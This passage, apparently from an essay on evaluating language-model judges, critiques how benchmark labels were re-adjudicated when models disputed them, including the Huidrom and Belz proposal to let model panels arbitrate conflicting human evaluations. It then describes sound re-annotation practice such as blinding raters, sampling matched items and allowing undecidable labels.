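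The pattern could also arise without the models misleading the adjudicators. A quotation makes a real error easy to confirm, and annotators are surely more likely to overlook an unsupported detail than to invent one. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and quotations could have influenced the adjudicators. To test this, a team could hide the models' output for a random half of the conflicts. If the adjudicators overturned far fewer labels in that half, an expert would need to check the labels overturned in the other half to find out whether the quotations had helped the adjudicators or misled them.

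Some of the overturned labels may reflect a change of standard. A SummEval summary is labeled "supported" only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. The adjudicators overturned 56 of 61 such labels, so either all three experts missed the problem each time or the adjudicators were stricter. A summary was labeled "unsupported" if even one expert took off a point, so it isn't surprising that other readers found many of those summaries acceptable.

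The rule for settling disputes also gave the models a vote. The two adjudicators agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of the SummEval ones, and discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, the label was decided by a majority of five votes, one each from the adjudicators, the original label and the two models. When both models reject the original label and the adjudicators are split, the vote is always three to two against the label, so the models' own votes decide whether they are counted as correct. This can have affected only a few summaries, at most five on QAGS-C, but a third human reader would have avoided the problem.

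### Letting models arbitrate between human evaluations

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, propose using model judgements to decide between conflicting human evaluations. They use results from a project in which other teams repeat published human evaluations of text-generating systems under closely matched conditions. In three cases, one repetition agreed with the original study and another contradicted it, and the organisers had no way to tell which repetition was right.

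Huidrom and Belz gave panels of language models the same instructions and texts as the human raters and compared each system's average score. In the first case, on explanations for fact-checks, three panels correlated with the original human scores at 0.84, 0.95 and 0.99, but with the contradictory repetition of the human evaluation at −0.25, −0.66 and 0.01. In the second, on meeting summaries, the contradictory repetition had a correlation of about zero with every other evaluation, while the others correlated with one another at 0.89 or more. In the third, human raters in the contradictory repetition gave the top score to a template-filling system that every other evaluation, human or model, ranked last.

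They argue that if the panels agree strongly with each other and with one side, the other side is probably mistaken. If the panels disagree among themselves, their scores can't show which side is wrong. This is a reasonable way to spot a botched study, since a confusing interface or a batch of careless raters would produce scores that match nothing else.

The evidence is weaker than the correlations make it seem. The first case compared only three systems, and two unrelated sets of scores for three systems will correlate at 0.95 or more about one time in ten. The nine panels in the second case were different combinations of the same six models, so some of their agreement came from sharing members. In all three cases, the original study and one of the repetitions agreed, and the models sided with that two-to-one majority. The cases therefore don't show whether models would be right to side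 with a minority of human evaluations.

The deeper difficulty is that models and human raters can make the same errors. If models and most raters overrate fluent writing, a careful repeat of the labelling that avoids this error will look like the outlier, and the models' votes will count against it. The proposal also uses averages over whole systems, in which many individual mistakes cancel out. A panel that ranks systems correctly can still be wrong about a large share of single items, so its accurate rankings don't justify overruling a gold label.

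### What a sound re-annotation needs

A recheck should include a random sample of the items on which the judge matched the label. The judge's true accuracy on yes-or-no items is then

true accuracy = (share matched × share of matches that hold up) + (share missed × share of misses overturned)

For the judge at the beginning of this section, that is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. The sample needn't be very large. On a benchmark of 2,000 items, the judge would match 1,600 labels, and a team could recheck all 400 misses and a random 300 of the matches. If 15 of the 300 labels turned out to be wrong, the estimated error rate among the matches would be 5%, give or take 2.5 points, which would add about two points of uncertainty either way to the judge's estimated accuracy. If the team rechecked only the misses, it would count every match as correct and report 88%.

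The raters should not see the original label or the models' verdicts and reasons, and they should not know which items are in dispute. If the disputed items arrive in a separate batch, raters will guess that something is wrong with the labels. Mixing disputed with undisputed items and shuffling the order of the answers takes almost no effort. A team that wants its raters to benefit from a model's reasons can show the reasons after the raters' first decision, record the decisions made before and after, and report how many changed.

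A reviewer's expertise matters more when checking matches than misses, because so few of the matches are wrong. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would dispute the labels on about 28 of the 300 sampled matches, and half of those disputes would be mistaken. The judge's estimated accuracy would drop to about 81%, three points too low. A second expert who checks the disputed labels without seeing the first expert's answers would catch most of these mistakes.

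Raters also need to be able to mark an item as undecidable. A rater forced to choose between the two replies about a running routine will pick one more or less at random. If ten of the judge's 20 misses are undecidable, forced choices will overturn about five labels, and the judge will gain five points from items on which neither it nor the annotators made a mistake. The team should report how many items were undecidable and leave them out of the accuracy figure. It should also do this for undecidable items among the matches, because otherwise the figure will exclude the judge's unlucky guesses but still count its lucky ones.
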